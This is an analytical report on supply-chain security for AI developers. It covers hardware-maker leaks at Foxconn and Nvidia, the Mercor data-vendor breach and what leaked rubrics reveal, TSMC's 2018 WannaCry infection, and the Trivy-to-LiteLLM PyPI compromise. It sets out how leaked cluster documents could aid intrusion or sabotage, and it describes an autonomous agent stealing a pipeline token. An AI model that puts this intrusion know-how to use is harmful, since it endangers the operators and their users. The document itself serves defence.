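Attackers also hit Luxshare, which assembles Apple products as Foxconn does, in January 2026, according to AppleInsider. Later that year the extortion group World Leaks published what it said were more than 200,000 files, or 630 GB, from the Indian manufacturer Tata Electronics. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *International Threats* (2026) reports that researchers found apparently confidential Apple and Tesla documents among them, including inspection papers for iPhone parts and engineering drawings. Tata confirmed an incident on some of its systems and said its operations had continued as normal.

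In December a new group, WhiteArmor, demanded $15 million from Foxconn for 55 GB of data. The company confirmed an attack but saw no sign of encryption and expected no material effect on its finances (Jones, 2026, *Foxconn confirms cyberattack following threat actor breach claim*). The data seems to differ in kind from what Nitrogen took. It consists of personal data on staff and job applicants, supplier information, purchasing documents and records of who may enter which factory, and the samples point to sites in China (BigGo Finance, 2026, *Taiwan's Hon Hai Hit by Hackers*). Nobody has found a link to the May attack.

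Nvidia's name appeared on two leak sites within about two weeks. A group called The Gentlemen listed the company on 18 November. Nvidia replied that it was investigating an incident at a "third-party partner" and had found no sign of harm to its own systems (Ferris, 2026, *NVIDIA Probes Gentlemen Ransomware Leak-Site Claim*). The group had listed Jentech, a Taiwanese company in Nvidia's MGX programme for server hardware, since early October and claimed to have taken more than 9 terabytes of data from it. *Zsarolók célkeresztjébe került az Nvidia* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026) suggests that the two listings are connected, but nobody has established this.

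On 3 December another group, INC Ransom, claimed to have stolen 650 GB of Nvidia files. According to *Ransomware Group Claims It Stole 650 GB of Nvidia Data* (Faisal, 2026), the group's description goes well beyond board drawings, listing firmware and debugging material for management controllers, plans for expanding data centres, details of where equipment has gone, and joint projects with customers including Oracle and Meta. A researcher at the news site Cybernews found data-centre configurations in samples of the files, along with references to Ingrasys, a Foxconn subsidiary that builds servers.

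Nobody has verified the files, and EconoTimes' *INC Ransom Claims 650 GB of Files Came From Nvidia* (2026) stresses that it is still unknown whether they came from Nvidia or from a partner. If they are genuine, they are the closest thing in public to a leak about an AI developer's own computing, because Meta trains its models in data centres that it designs itself.

### What builders know about an AI cluster

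Server builders supply both sectors because they put Nvidia's and AMD's chips on boards and into racks, which AI developers and their cloud providers buy. Foxconn's customers include Google and Microsoft as well as Nvidia, so an attack on one company could expose both Nvidia's board specifications and a Google test document.

A cluster is a large group of servers wired together to train or run models. An intruder could learn about the machines from the companies that build the servers, and about the building from the electricians, cooling firms and cabling contractors who work on it. The table lists what these suppliers typically know, though a careful operator will tell its contractors less.

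| What the vendor knows | What an intruder could do with it | What the intruder would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Layout: the number, type and position of racks | Estimate how much computing a site has, and find its most important rooms | A way past the guards |
| Network: cable plans, switch models, sometimes address ranges | Plan a route from an ordinary office machine to the servers | A foothold inside the network |
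| Management controllers: firmware versions, debugging methods, factory passwords | Look for flaws in advance, or try passwords that nobody has changed | A connection to the controllers |
| Power and cooling: supply lines, pumps and the equipment that controls them | Work out which single failure would stop the most machines | Access to the building or its control systems |

The management controller deserves the most attention. It runs even while the server is off, and anyone who controls it can restart the machine, replace its firmware or install a different operating system. An intruder with leaked firmware could buy a similar server second-hand and look for flaws in private, much as Eclypsium's researchers studied AMI's code. The intruder could then carry out the attack on the real cluster quickly.

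But operators normally put the controllers on a separate network that ordinary users can't reach, so even an intruder with a working exploit still has to get onto that network. A wiring diagram could help the intruder do so by showing a machine connected to both networks.

Physical attacks need people on site, and most extortion groups have no interest in them, but a foreign state might. A rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs draws about 120 kilowatts and can't run for long without liquid cooling, so somebody who knew which pumps served which hall could do a lot of damage by sabotaging a few of them. But training programs save their progress regularly, so in a short outage the developer would usually lose hours or days of work, not the whole model.

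None of these documents contains model weights, and much of what they do contain was arguably never very secret. Nvidia publishes recommended layouts for clusters of its machines, and Meta, Microsoft and Google have released server and rack designs through the Open Compute Project, an industry group for sharing them. AppleInsider thought the Apple papers had little use for anyone without an Apple server to hand. This seems right for brackets, rack sizes and paint colours, but it doesn't hold for debugging instructions and unpublished firmware, which help in finding flaws, or for anything that shows how a particular site is wired. Twenty files of that sort would probably be more useful to an attacker than most of Nitrogen's 8 terabytes.

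### Developers that own their hardware and developers that rent

Chip companies' experience applies almost directly to AI developers, because the manufacturers are the same and, in some cases, so are the files. An AI developer that sends a server design to Foxconn takes the same risk that Intel and AMD took when they sent specifications to Gigabyte.

Some AI developers are more exposed than others. Google and Meta design many of their own servers and data centres, so manufacturers hold drawings that the two companies own. OpenAI and Anthropic have rented most of their computing, so the drawings belong to a cloud provider and the developer may never have seen them. The public evidence fits this pattern. Extortion groups have named Google and Meta, along with Oracle, which rents computing to AI developers. No one has publicly described an OpenAI or Anthropic document among the samples from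 a hardware maker. That is weak evidence of safety, because the groups choose what to show and have released very little of what they claim to hold.

Renting from a cloud provider gives a developer some protection, because someone who steals the provider's rack drawings doesn't learn which racks run whose model. That protection mostly disappears when a provider builds a whole campus for one developer, as Oracle and its partners have done for OpenAI at Abilene, Texas, because the tenant is then publicly known. But a developer that rents has no contract with the server builder, so it can't tell the builder what to delete and may depend on the cloud provider to hear about a theft.

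OpenAI moved towards a more exposed position in November 2025, when it announced that it would work with Foxconn to design data-centre hardware for manufacture in the United States. As a developer designs more of its own hardware, its files at a manufacturer will more closely resemble those that Nvidia and Apple appear to have had at Foxconn.

A developer has to share drawings to get its servers built, but it can withhold information the factory doesn't need. A manufacturer can assemble and test a rack without the final passwords, the addresses the machines will use or a plan of the hall they will stand in. The firms that install the rack will need some of those details later, but not the firmware's source code.

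## Training data and methods held by data vendors

A data vendor's files describe what an AI developer wants its next model to do and often what its current model gets wrong, whereas a server drawing describes a machine already designed.

Developers need these vendors because training requires a way to tell good answers from bad ones. A computer can do much of this checking for software by running the code, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or advertising copy. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) explains that AI companies have therefore paid professionals billions of dollars to write down in detail what counts as doing a job well.

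### From a specification to training data

The developer begins with a task specification, which sets out the subject, kind of question, difficulty and number of examples it wants. It usually adds general rules for grading. The vendor finds people with the right background and gives them instructions based on the specification.

A contractor writes a question that a user might ask, an ideal answer, and a rubric, which is a list of criteria for scoring other answers. 凤凰网 describes a former journalist, under the pseudonym Katya, who joined several hundred people doing this work on a project at the data vendor Mercor. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results.

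The developer can train the model to imitate the ideal answers in the finished examples. It can also use a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a second model scores them against the rubric, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Or the developer can keep some of the questions out of training and use them as a test.

Katya never learned whose model she was training, because her managers referred to the customer only as "the client". Withholding the name is a sensible precaution because it limits what a contractor can reveal. But someone at the vendor has to know the name, and a thief who copies the vendor's internal messages may be able to match projects to customers.

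Her next job was to grade conversations between a chatbot and what seemed to be real users, many of whom were apparently in Malaysia and Vietnam and practising their English. So a vendor's workers may also see what an AI developer's customers type.

### What a rubric gives away

Suppose a developer wants its model to review commercial leases and asks for 5,000 questions from property lawyers, each about a lease of at least 60 pages and a later amendment to it. In this invented example, the order alone suggests that the developer is planning a product for law firms or landlords, and the instructions reveal more.

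| Line in the instructions | What a rival could infer |
|---|---|
| Add 5 points if the answer uses the rent in the amendment, not the rent in the original lease | The model tends to overlook later changes to a document |
| Deduct 8 points for citing a clause that is in neither document | The model makes up clauses, and the developer thinks this is the worst mistake |
| Deduct 4 points for advising the user to see a lawyer without answering the question | Earlier training probably made the model too cautious |
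| Discard any question that the current model gets right more than once in four attempts | The developer is paying only for questions that the model usually fails |

A rival could use this to release a similar product first, or to warn law firms about the made-up clauses. A leaked rubric on dangerous requests might do more harm, because it could show where the developer draws the line between answering and refusing.

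These inferences can be wrong, because a developer may penalise a mistake that it fears but has never seen the model make. The rubric also doesn't show how the developer combines the lease questions with its other data or how long it trains on them, and the vendor doesn't need to know these things.

### The breach at Mercor

Mercor started in 2023 as a recruitment platform and turned to training data when AI developers kept asking it for experts. It says about 30,000 professionals now work through it each week. Investors valued it at $10 billion in October 2025, and its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

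In late March 2026, attackers got into Mercor through a poisoned version of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects applications to AI models. On 30 March, Lapsus$, the name behind the 2022 Nvidia leak, said it had Mercor's data. Mercor confirmed a breach the next day, according to the compliance blog ComplianceHub.

Mercor confirmed very little that spring. It said that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack, that it had moved quickly to contain the incident, and that outside investigators were working on it (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Mercor did not answer questions about what Lapsus$ said it had taken.

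The Record reported that Lapsus$ claimed on its website to have hundreds of gigabytes of data, while other outlets gave a total of about 4 terabytes. The samples on its leak site, which Nolan describes from TechCrunch's reporting, included what appeared to be Slack data, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples can't confirm the total, but if they are genuine, the group had accessed some of Mercor's systems or bought files from someone who had.

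The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) breaks the 4 terabytes down into 939 GB of source code, a 211 GB user database, and roughly 3 terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. The article presents the total as Mercor's finding but attributes the breakdown to court filings and the hackers' claims. Hausfeld, one of the law firms suing Mercor, says on its *Mercor Data Breach* page that its complaint took these figures from public reporting, so the court filings are not independent evidence.

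By this breakdown, almost three-quarters of the stolen data is video and identity documents, and no entry is listed for customers' training data. Such data could still have been taken, because a million pages of plain text take up only a few gigabytes. Every rubric Mercor ever handled could be in the database or the Slack messages without noticeably changing the total.

### How Mercor's customers responded

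Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely within days, reportedly because it feared its training methods might have been exposed. A Meta spokesperson later confirmed the pause to The Wall Street Journal and said the company was investigating, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. OpenAI continued its projects with Mercor. It said the breach had not affected its users' data and that it was checking whether its proprietary training data had been exposed, Benzinga reported. Anthropic made no public comment at the time.

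Meta's decision is weak evidence that the attackers took something important. Meta may well have known more than the public did, but OpenAI presumably did too, and it carried on. Meta could also stop more easily than most customers, because it had bought nearly half of Scale AI, one of Mercor's main competitors, in 2025.

In findings published on 25 June, Mercor (2026) reported that the breach affected the sensitive information of "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and that there was no evidence of fraud using the data. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* adds that, according to the company, the impact on customers' data was limited because many customers run the work on their own platforms. Mercor said it had told each customer what the investigation found about that customer.

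The statement about experts could be consistent with the lawsuits. One lawsuit refers to more than 40,000 people, which is under 1% of five million. Mercor could call that a very limited subset, though the breach would still be large by most standards.

The statement about customers is harder to judge, because Mercor hasn't said publicly which customers' data the attackers took or what kind it was. If Bloomberg is right that the group that got into Claude Mythos Preview guessed the model's location partly from details in the Mercor breach, the breach must have exposed some customer data. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the result of its own check.

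Teiss writes that Meta has ended its work with Mercor, while most other reports describe a pause. The practical difference may be small, since Meta still had not resumed the work in late July, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂* (茄子, 2026), which relays reporting from The Information and WIRED.

Mercor kept growing after it lost Meta as a customer. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from companies that build AI models. About two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors. In July the company was discussing new investment at a $20 billion valuation. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers. This suggests that those three thought the damage was tolerable, or that they couldn't easily find as many experts elsewhere.

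By the end of the year, Mercor's critics had turned to what it sells openly. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reported that Mercor intends to open an office in Asia in 2027 and is looking for customers there, including Chinese AI developers. The founders of two competitors, Scale AI and Micro1, attacked Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, replied that those clients bring in less than 1% of revenue and denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. Micro1's founder has an obvious interest in the dispute because the company competes with Mercor for the same contracts.

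### Contractors' identity documents and screens

Mercor's contractors have the clearest complaint against it. The first sued on 1 April, a day after the company confirmed the breach. Three weeks later, Bindley (2026), in *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*, counted at least seven proposed class actions.

One complaint alleges that Mercor didn't use multifactor authentication, encrypt sensitive data or limit which staff could see it. HR Dive lists negligence, breach of privacy and unfair competition among the legal claims. Mercor calls the allegations speculative and says it complies with the law. No court is known to have ruled on them.

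Some of the claims may never reach a jury because, according to ClaimsHero, a firm seeking clients among the contractors, Mercor's agreement with its workers sends disputes to private arbitration. ClaimsHero is therefore filing large numbers of individual claims instead of a class action. In June, Mercor offered affected contractors free credit monitoring (*Notice of Data Breach*, 2026), which helps against bank accounts being opened in their name but does nothing about stolen recordings of their faces and voices.

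Chip suppliers also hold personal data. The group that attacked Foxconn in December 2026 appears to have taken records of staff and job applicants. Every employer keeps such records, but a data vendor's whole business is finding people, checking who they are and recording what they do. According to Hausfeld, the complaint lists recorded interviews, face data, background checks, tax and bank details, and screenshots of contractors' own computers taken by a monitoring program called Insightful.

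The screenshots could harm companies that have never dealt with Mercor. Its contractors are lawyers, doctors, engineers and bankers, and many have other jobs. According to ComplianceHub's summary, a complaint filed in Texas alleges that the program captured source code, trade secrets and confidential messages between lawyers and clients, and that Mercor passed such material to AI developers for training. The plaintiffs point out that Mercor had made its contractors promise not to disclose other employers' confidential information.

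If the plaintiffs are right about that, an AI developer might have unknowingly received stolen secrets from its data vendor, as well as losing its own. A chip company is unlikely to receive stolen secrets from a firm that builds its boards, though it could if the firm reused a competitor's design.

The personal data may also help an intruder get into an AI developer's systems. Someone with a contractor's passport, CV and interview recording has most of what they need to impersonate that contractor, either to the vendor's help desk or in a new job application. Nobody has reported such a case after the Mercor breach, but it would be a natural next step for Lapsus$, which is known for tricking help desk staff into giving it access.

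### Scale AI's open documents

A vendor can expose its customers' methods without being attacked. In June 2025, Business Insider found that Scale AI was running projects for Google, Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that the journalists read thousands of pages in 85 documents, some of them marked confidential. The documents included at least seven confidential Google instruction manuals. According to Business Insider, these described problems Google saw in its chatbot Bard, such as trouble with complex questions.

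Other files listed contractors' email addresses and pay. Scale AI said it was investigating and had switched off public sharing for documents on its systems. Awesome Capital (2025), a blog that reposted the New York Post's story, notes that nothing indicated the open files had led to a breach. This is only limited reassurance, because people can read open documents without breaking into anything, so there may be no intrusion to discover. Links to the files can also spread through forwarded messages and former contractors' browser histories.

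Contractors called the system "incredibly janky", but it is understandable that Scale AI used it. A vendor that has to add hundreds of people to a project in a day, and may lose the project the next week, saves a lot of work by not requiring accounts or managing permissions carefully. Katya's first project at Mercor, for example, stopped two days after she started, and the invitation to her second arrived 45 minutes before the introductory call.

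Anyone with the link could also edit some of the documents. An outsider could have changed the instructions, leading contractors to unknowingly produce wrong examples that the customer then trained on. There is no sign that anyone did this.

Staff who change jobs can also take this material with them. In September 2025 Scale AI sued Mercor, alleging that a Scale employee had taken documents while being recruited by Mercor. Chip companies have fought many similar lawsuits.

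### How much the material would help a rival

The public evidence doesn't settle what a rival could have gained from the Mercor files. Shortly after the breach, Kannegieter wrote in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that it was unclear how much finished data or information about methods had leaked, as opposed to data about the experts, and little has come out since to clarify this.

Kannegieter nevertheless thinks such thefts could matter a lot. The sellers allegedly wanted $1 million for a copy, with no promise of exclusivity. Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. If the files covered a good share of Mercor's projects, a buyer would get months of expert work for less than one day of those payments.

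The comparison shows what the data cost to make, not what it is worth to a buyer. A price of $1 million could mean that the data was a bargain, that the sellers had mostly passports and interview videos, or that they knew few AI companies would risk buying stolen files from an extortion group.

The files' usefulness also depends on their contents. A rival could train on finished questions and answers almost at once. Rubrics take more work, because the rival has to generate its own answers and score them, but they can keep improving a model after it has learned everything in the ideal answers. Knowing which methods worked could help the rival avoid expensive failed experiments. Information about a developer's current weak points would probably lose its value soonest, since the developer's next model may not have them.

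Developers also order questions that their own model gets wrong. Another company's model may get different questions wrong, so much of the stolen set might teach it nothing new.

Kannegieter expects Chinese developers to be the most eager buyers, and cites Anthropic's accusation that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax trained on huge numbers of Claude's answers. But there is no public evidence that any of them bought the Mercor files, and they can buy expert data legally. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* relays a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. That spending shows that expert data is valuable, but it also makes a theft matter less, because a lab that can order new data to address its own model's weaknesses has less use for old data made for another company's model.

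A leak can harm a developer even if no rival sees the files. If its private test questions circulate online, they may end up in the training data of later models, including the developer's own. High scores on the test would then partly reflect memorization. The developer can write a new test, but it can't directly compare the results with its older models' scores on the old one.

### Comparison with chip recipes and designs

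A chip factory's most valuable secrets are its process recipes, which set the temperatures, pressures, gas flows and timings for hundreds of manufacturing steps and are tuned to particular machines. Intel long followed a policy called Copy Exactly!, under which each new factory reproduced the original's equipment and settings down to small details, because small differences could reduce the share of working chips. Intel considered this necessary even though it had the whole recipe, the engineers who wrote it and the same equipment suppliers, so a thief with only the recipe would find it much harder to make working chips.

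A chip design depends less on tacit skill, but someone still has to manufacture the chip, usually in a factory that uses the process it was designed for. If a competitor sells a copy, the design's owner can buy one and examine it under a microscope.

Stolen training data can be used without a factory. Any company that already trains models can add the files to its next training run, and the finished model may show no clear sign of where its abilities came from, so the data's owner might never find out. Using the data does take computing power and people who know how to train a model, which most criminals lack but all of the developer's real competitors have.

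Stolen training data is easier to use and harder to trace than a chipmaker's secrets, but a single batch is usually worth far less. A chip design is a complete product, while 5,000 questions about leases would improve only one of the thousands of skills that a general model needs. A theft that covered most of a developer's projects over several years would be much more valuable, and a large data vendor is one of the few places outside the developer where a thief could find that much data.

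### Keeping the work on the developer's platform

A chip company has to send its drawings to the firm that builds its boards, but an AI developer has more choice about what to share with a data vendor because it mainly needs the vendor's workers. They can log in to the developer's own platform, read the instructions and leave the finished work there, so that the vendor keeps only their personal records and timesheets. Mercor said this arrangement limited the harm the breach did to customers. That is plausible, but Mercor is also the company with the most to lose.

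Moving the work onto the developer's own platform gives more outsiders a login to the developer's systems, which is how a contractor's account came to give access to Mythos Preview. It also protects the developer's material less well if the vendor monitors its contractors with screenshots, because each screenshot may capture part of a question or rubric, which the vendor then stores. The developer should therefore also ask the vendor to turn the screenshots off, or at least to delete them within days.

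## Infected equipment and poisoned software from suppliers

The breaches at Foxconn and Mercor involved information that suppliers held about their customers. Suppliers can also do harm through the products they deliver. A customer that buys a factory machine or downloads a program normally runs whatever code came with it, on its own network and with its own permissions. Anyone who has altered the product beforehand doesn't need a login or a flaw in the customer's defences, because the customer installs the harmful code. The supplier often doesn't know that anything is wrong, and the best-known chip case doesn't seem to have been a deliberate attack.

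### The 2018 infection at TSMC

On 3 August 2018, TSMC staff were installing a new tool, the industry's word for a machine that processes silicon wafers. The tool carried a variant of WannaCry, a worm that had infected hundreds of thousands of computers worldwide in May 2017. WannaCry spreads between Windows computers through a flaw in file sharing, without anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft had issued a fix in March 2017, so the worm could spread this way only among machines that nobody had updated for well over a year.

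TSMC's procedure was to scan a new tool on an isolated system before connecting it. According to Chen, who covered the company's press conference for the Taipei Times, staff connected this tool without scanning it, and the worm spread through TSMC's private network to tools at other plants. TSMC later acknowledged in its annual report that its firewalls had not effectively stopped the worm.

Many of the tools ran Windows 7 without the fix. The chief executive, C.C. Wei, explained that TSMC can update them only with the equipment supplier's help and during downtime, which chip factories try to minimize. Infected machines crashed or kept restarting. Although WannaCry is ransomware, Wei said that it had encrypted none of the company's data and that nobody had demanded a ransom.

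By 2 p.m. on Sunday, TSMC had recovered about 80% of the affected tools (TSMC, 2018). It recovered the rest on Monday 6 August, so the outage lasted about three days at most. The factories making its most advanced chips took the longest to recover.

Published figures for the cost differ by a factor of three, mainly because they measure different things.

| Figure | Origin | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
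| About $256 million | TSMC's estimate on 5 August of 3% of the quarter's revenue | Reduction in the quarter's sales, using the top of TSMC's forecast |
| $169 million to $171 million | TSMC's estimate on 6 August of 2% of revenue | The same reduction, after a faster recovery than expected |
| $85 million (NT$2,596 million) | TSMC's annual report for 2018 | The loss recorded in the accounts as a production cost |

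The Hacker News (2018) used the $256 million figure, which TSMC had replaced by the end of the press conference. The $85 million is almost exactly 1% of the quarter's revenue, which matches the one-percentage-point fall in gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) that TSMC had predicted from the start. Much of the missing revenue was only delayed, as TSMC (2018) reported in its October results that it had made up about 75% of the affected shipments within the same quarter.

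The Hacker News also wrote that the virus spread to more than 10,000 machines. TSMC's statements don't include this count. Chang and Hsu (2018) reported in *Virus not result of deliberate attack* that Wei said TSMC had installed more than 10,000 tools in the past. Somebody may have mistaken that number for the number infected. The count could be that high if it included ordinary computers, but it is too doubtful to rely on.

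Accounts also disagree about whose fault it was. The Hacker News quoted a statement that a supplier had installed tainted software without a virus scan, whereas Wei called the outbreak TSMC's mistake. The annual report is consistent with both, since it attributes the outbreak to an error TSMC's staff made while installing equipment that already contained the malware. Wei would not name the supplier. Regardless of who infected the tool, only TSMC could have stopped the malware from spreading from one machine to several factories.

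Chip factories face the same kind of failure with materials. In January 2019, TSMC found that a substandard batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical used to print circuits, had contaminated wafers. The company's preliminary estimate of the loss was NT$6.1 billion, more than twice what the virus had cost.

### How attackers got from Trivy to LiteLLM

Software makers build most programs partly from other people's free packages. When a programmer types the name of a Python package, an installer fetches it from a public repository called PyPI, along with any other packages that package needs. The installer usually takes the newest version unless the programmer asks for a particular one. Companies repeat this many times a day in build pipelines, which automatically assemble, test and publish software whenever somebody changes it. To do that work, a pipeline usually holds credentials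 for the company's code, cloud accounts and other systems.

LiteLLM, the tool behind the Mercor breach, is one of these packages, and people install it 15 to 20 million times in a typical week. The attackers reached it through Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security that scans software for known flaws.

The first theft took place in late February 2026. According to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw exploited a misconfigured automated process at Trivy and stole a powerful access token. Technical blogger Robert counts Trivy among seven major code repositories hit in the same campaign. Aqua Security replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some, which left the attackers a way back in (Aqua Security, 2026).

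On 19 March a criminal group known as TeamPCP used this remaining access to publish an infected version of Trivy. It also altered 76 of the 77 version labels on the component that runs Trivy inside build pipelines. Each label points to a copy of the code, and its owner can point it to a different copy. Pipelines that requested an altered label therefore received the attackers' code, even if they had used that version safely for months. According to *GHSA-69fq-xp46-6x23*, an entry in the security company Wiz's database of flaws, the infected program was available for about three hours and the altered labels for 12.

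LiteLLM's pipeline used Trivy to check LiteLLM for flaws. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain how this check exposed the tokens for publishing new releases to the attackers. The pipeline did not specify a version of Trivy, and all of its steps shared one environment where the tokens were permanently stored. The infected scanner could therefore read them, although it did not need them. Dholakia and Jaff run LiteLLM, so they have some interest in stressing Trivy's part in the attack, but two of the three faults they list are in their own pipeline.

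On 24 March at 10:39 UTC the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, and 13 minutes later they uploaded 1.82.8. The first version ran its malicious code when an application used the affected part of LiteLLM. The second added a file that Python reads every time it starts, so its malicious code could run even if no application used LiteLLM. The code searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, encrypted what it found and sent it to a domain whose name resembled LiteLLM's.

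Accounts differ on how the two versions reached PyPI. CloudSEK (2026), a security company, wrote that LiteLLM's infected pipeline had built and published them, while LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes a direct upload that bypassed the pipeline. CloudSEK told The Hacker News (2026) that the accounts cover different stages of one attack. PyPI's security advisory is consistent with this, as it describes a token stolen through Trivy and then used for an upload. LiteLLM's public source code stayed clean throughout, so a customer who read it before installing the package would have found nothing wrong.

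*LiteLLM PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) describes an attack that was exposed by a bug in the malicious code. A plugin for the coding tool Cursor installed LiteLLM as a dependency on a machine at the company FutureSearch. The malicious code in the package then started copies of itself until the machine ran out of memory. It would have run silently if the attackers had tested it better.

### The download and exposure figures

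According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the two LiteLLM versions remained available for general download for 2 hours and 32 minutes after upload. LiteLLM says PyPI blocked them after about 40 minutes, and most coverage repeats this. PyPI's figure is much more convincing because PyPI runs the repository and received the first complaint 79 minutes after the upload, when, by LiteLLM's account, the versions were already blocked.

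The number of downloads also fits the longer period. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. At its usual rate, LiteLLM would get only 60,000 to 80,000 downloads in 40 minutes across all versions. Over two and a half hours, the count implies that 40% to 50% of installations took the newest version, which is PyPI's own estimate. Fewer than 119,000 machines may have been infected, because one pipeline may download the same package many times.

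In August 2026, two security companies published counts of the organisations exposed. CloudSEK reported more than 2,500 companies and 434,000 build pipelines. Hudson Rock's *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) describes a 153 GB archive of 433,909 stolen files. The company matched 118,829 of them to 2,488 corporate web domains.

The figure of 434,000 pipelines is wrong, or at least badly labelled. CloudSEK told The Hacker News that it had counted captured files and data thefts, and that each file corresponds roughly to one job. A busy pipeline can run hundreds of jobs in a few days. CloudSEK's list shows 5,642 runs for the telecoms company Orange alone.

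The number of organisations is better supported, though it is not a count of victims. Each captured file records the settings of the machine it came from, often including server names and the email address of the programmer whose change started the job. CloudSEK used these details to match files to organisations, checked each match by a second method and withheld it if the two results disagreed. Hudson Rock found that email addresses alone can mislead. One file contained an email address at the radio company SiriusXM, but the server names showed that the file came from a subsidiary, AdsWizz.

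A match shows where a file came from, but not whether it held anything useful or whether anyone used it. Volkswagen, for example, appears with 2,242 runs but no exposed secrets. Hudson Rock could not match nearly three-quarters of its files to an owner, and some of those unmatched files contain working passwords. The two companies' totals are close enough that they probably analysed the same stolen archive, so their agreement is little evidence that the archive is complete.

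SOCRadar found that 95% of the 2,188 organisations in its version of the data first appear before 24 March, too early to have installed the malicious LiteLLM. The earliest entry is from 19 March, 18 minutes after the attackers published the infected Trivy. Most of these organisations must therefore have been exposed through Trivy, even though the headlines called it a LiteLLM breach. The theft ran from 19 to 24 March, though the counts did not come out until August.

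Some of the later harm, including the breach at Mercor, is well established. The European Union's cybersecurity service concluded with high confidence that attackers had used the Trivy compromise to enter a European Commission cloud account, from which they took about 92 GB of compressed data. On 27 March the attackers published infected versions of another package from the communications company Telnyx. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reported in August that some stolen keys still worked.

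CloudSEK's list includes the chip companies Samsung and MediaTek, and SOCRadar's also includes Nvidia. CloudSEK wrote that large AI companies and model providers were exposed too, but the partial list it published with its report doesn't name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. SOCRadar found OpenAI keys from 157 organisations. A thief could use these keys to run OpenAI's models at a customer's expense, and perhaps to see some of that customer's data, but they don't give access to OpenAI's internal systems.

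CloudSEK, which sells a product for monitoring AI systems, called this the largest supply-chain attack on AI infrastructure. Trend Micro, another security company, concluded that the attackers had not specifically targeted AI. That fits the evidence better, because they began with a general-purpose scanner and most of the exposure came from it. But Trend Micro also pointed out that a tool like LiteLLM gathers keys for many services in one place, which makes it valuable even to attackers who aren't targeting AI.

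### What the two cases have in common

Trained staff installed TSMC's infected tool, which arrived on a known day. Pipelines downloaded LiteLLM whenever they ran, and nobody at FutureSearch had chosen to install it. The infected package also had a wider reach, since it went to everyone who requested the newest version during those hours, while an infected machine could harm one customer.

The harm was also much easier to see at TSMC. Factory staff notice within minutes when machines stop, and TSMC could calculate its loss. At organisations that lost credentials, systems kept working, and some of those organisations learned of the theft from a stranger's list five months later. An AI developer could suffer either kind of harm. A worm in a training cluster would stop work much as it did at TSMC, while malware that copied credentials from the same cluster might give an attacker a way to reach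 the model weights.

The two failures were most alike in what the bad product could reach once it arrived. At TSMC, a tool in one factory could reach tools in others, and at LiteLLM, a scanner could reach publishing tokens. Any check on a supplier's product can fail, but both customers had very few other safeguards in case theirs did.

### Whether scanning works for software

TSMC responded with a mechanism that blocks machines from joining its network unless they have passed the checks. Wei said it was "not possible for humans not to make mistakes" and that the mechanism would work without human involvement, according to ITPro's *TSMC cyber attack was apparently caused by WannaCry* (2018). TSMC also strengthened the firewalls between tools and between factories. The chip industry later put requirements for checking equipment before delivery into a standard, SEMI E187.

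An AI developer can copy this for servers, which arrive in batches and can wait a day for inspection. It works much less well for software packages, because a large project may depend on hundreds of them and many change every week. Scanners are also best at finding known malware. WannaCry was 15 months old when it reached TSMC, so any decent scanner would have recognised it, whereas the malicious code in LiteLLM was new.

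Security scanners can also create danger. LiteLLM's developers were following security advice when they ran Trivy, and the attack came in through it. A scanner has to read a lot to do its job, so it should run somewhere that contains nothing worth stealing.

Pinning a package to one exact version avoids part of the problem because the installer ignores newer ones. LiteLLM's official image, a ready-made bundle of the program and everything it needs, used pinned versions and was unaffected. But the altered Trivy labels show that a version number isn't enough if somebody can change what it refers to. PyPI recommends a lock file, which also records a checksum, a short code calculated from the package's contents. If the contents change, the checksum won't match and the installer will reject the package. The lock file has to cover the packages that other packages bring in, or a case like FutureSearch's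 can still happen.

PyPI has since made pinning by version number somewhat safer. It announced that it now rejects new files for any release more than 14 days old (quoted in Willison, 2026), so someone who steals a publishing token can't add a poisoned file to an old version that many people trust.

Pinned software still needs updates, but a customer can reduce the danger by waiting a few days before installing them. PyPI suggests three days as an example. PyPI removed the malicious LiteLLM in under three hours and the malicious Telnyx package in under four, and the altered Trivy labels lasted about 12 hours. Even a one-day delay would have protected a customer from all three.

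Even if everyone waited to install new releases, security researchers could still find malware, because they routinely scan new uploads to PyPI without relying on them. Reports from trusted researchers automatically triggered the removal of the Telnyx package. Waiting could still make some malware harder to find, since FutureSearch found the LiteLLM attack by installing the compromised package. A more serious weakness is that attackers can adapt. Malicious code that did nothing for its first two weeks would outlast a three-day delay, and would probably also pass a trial run on an isolated machine.

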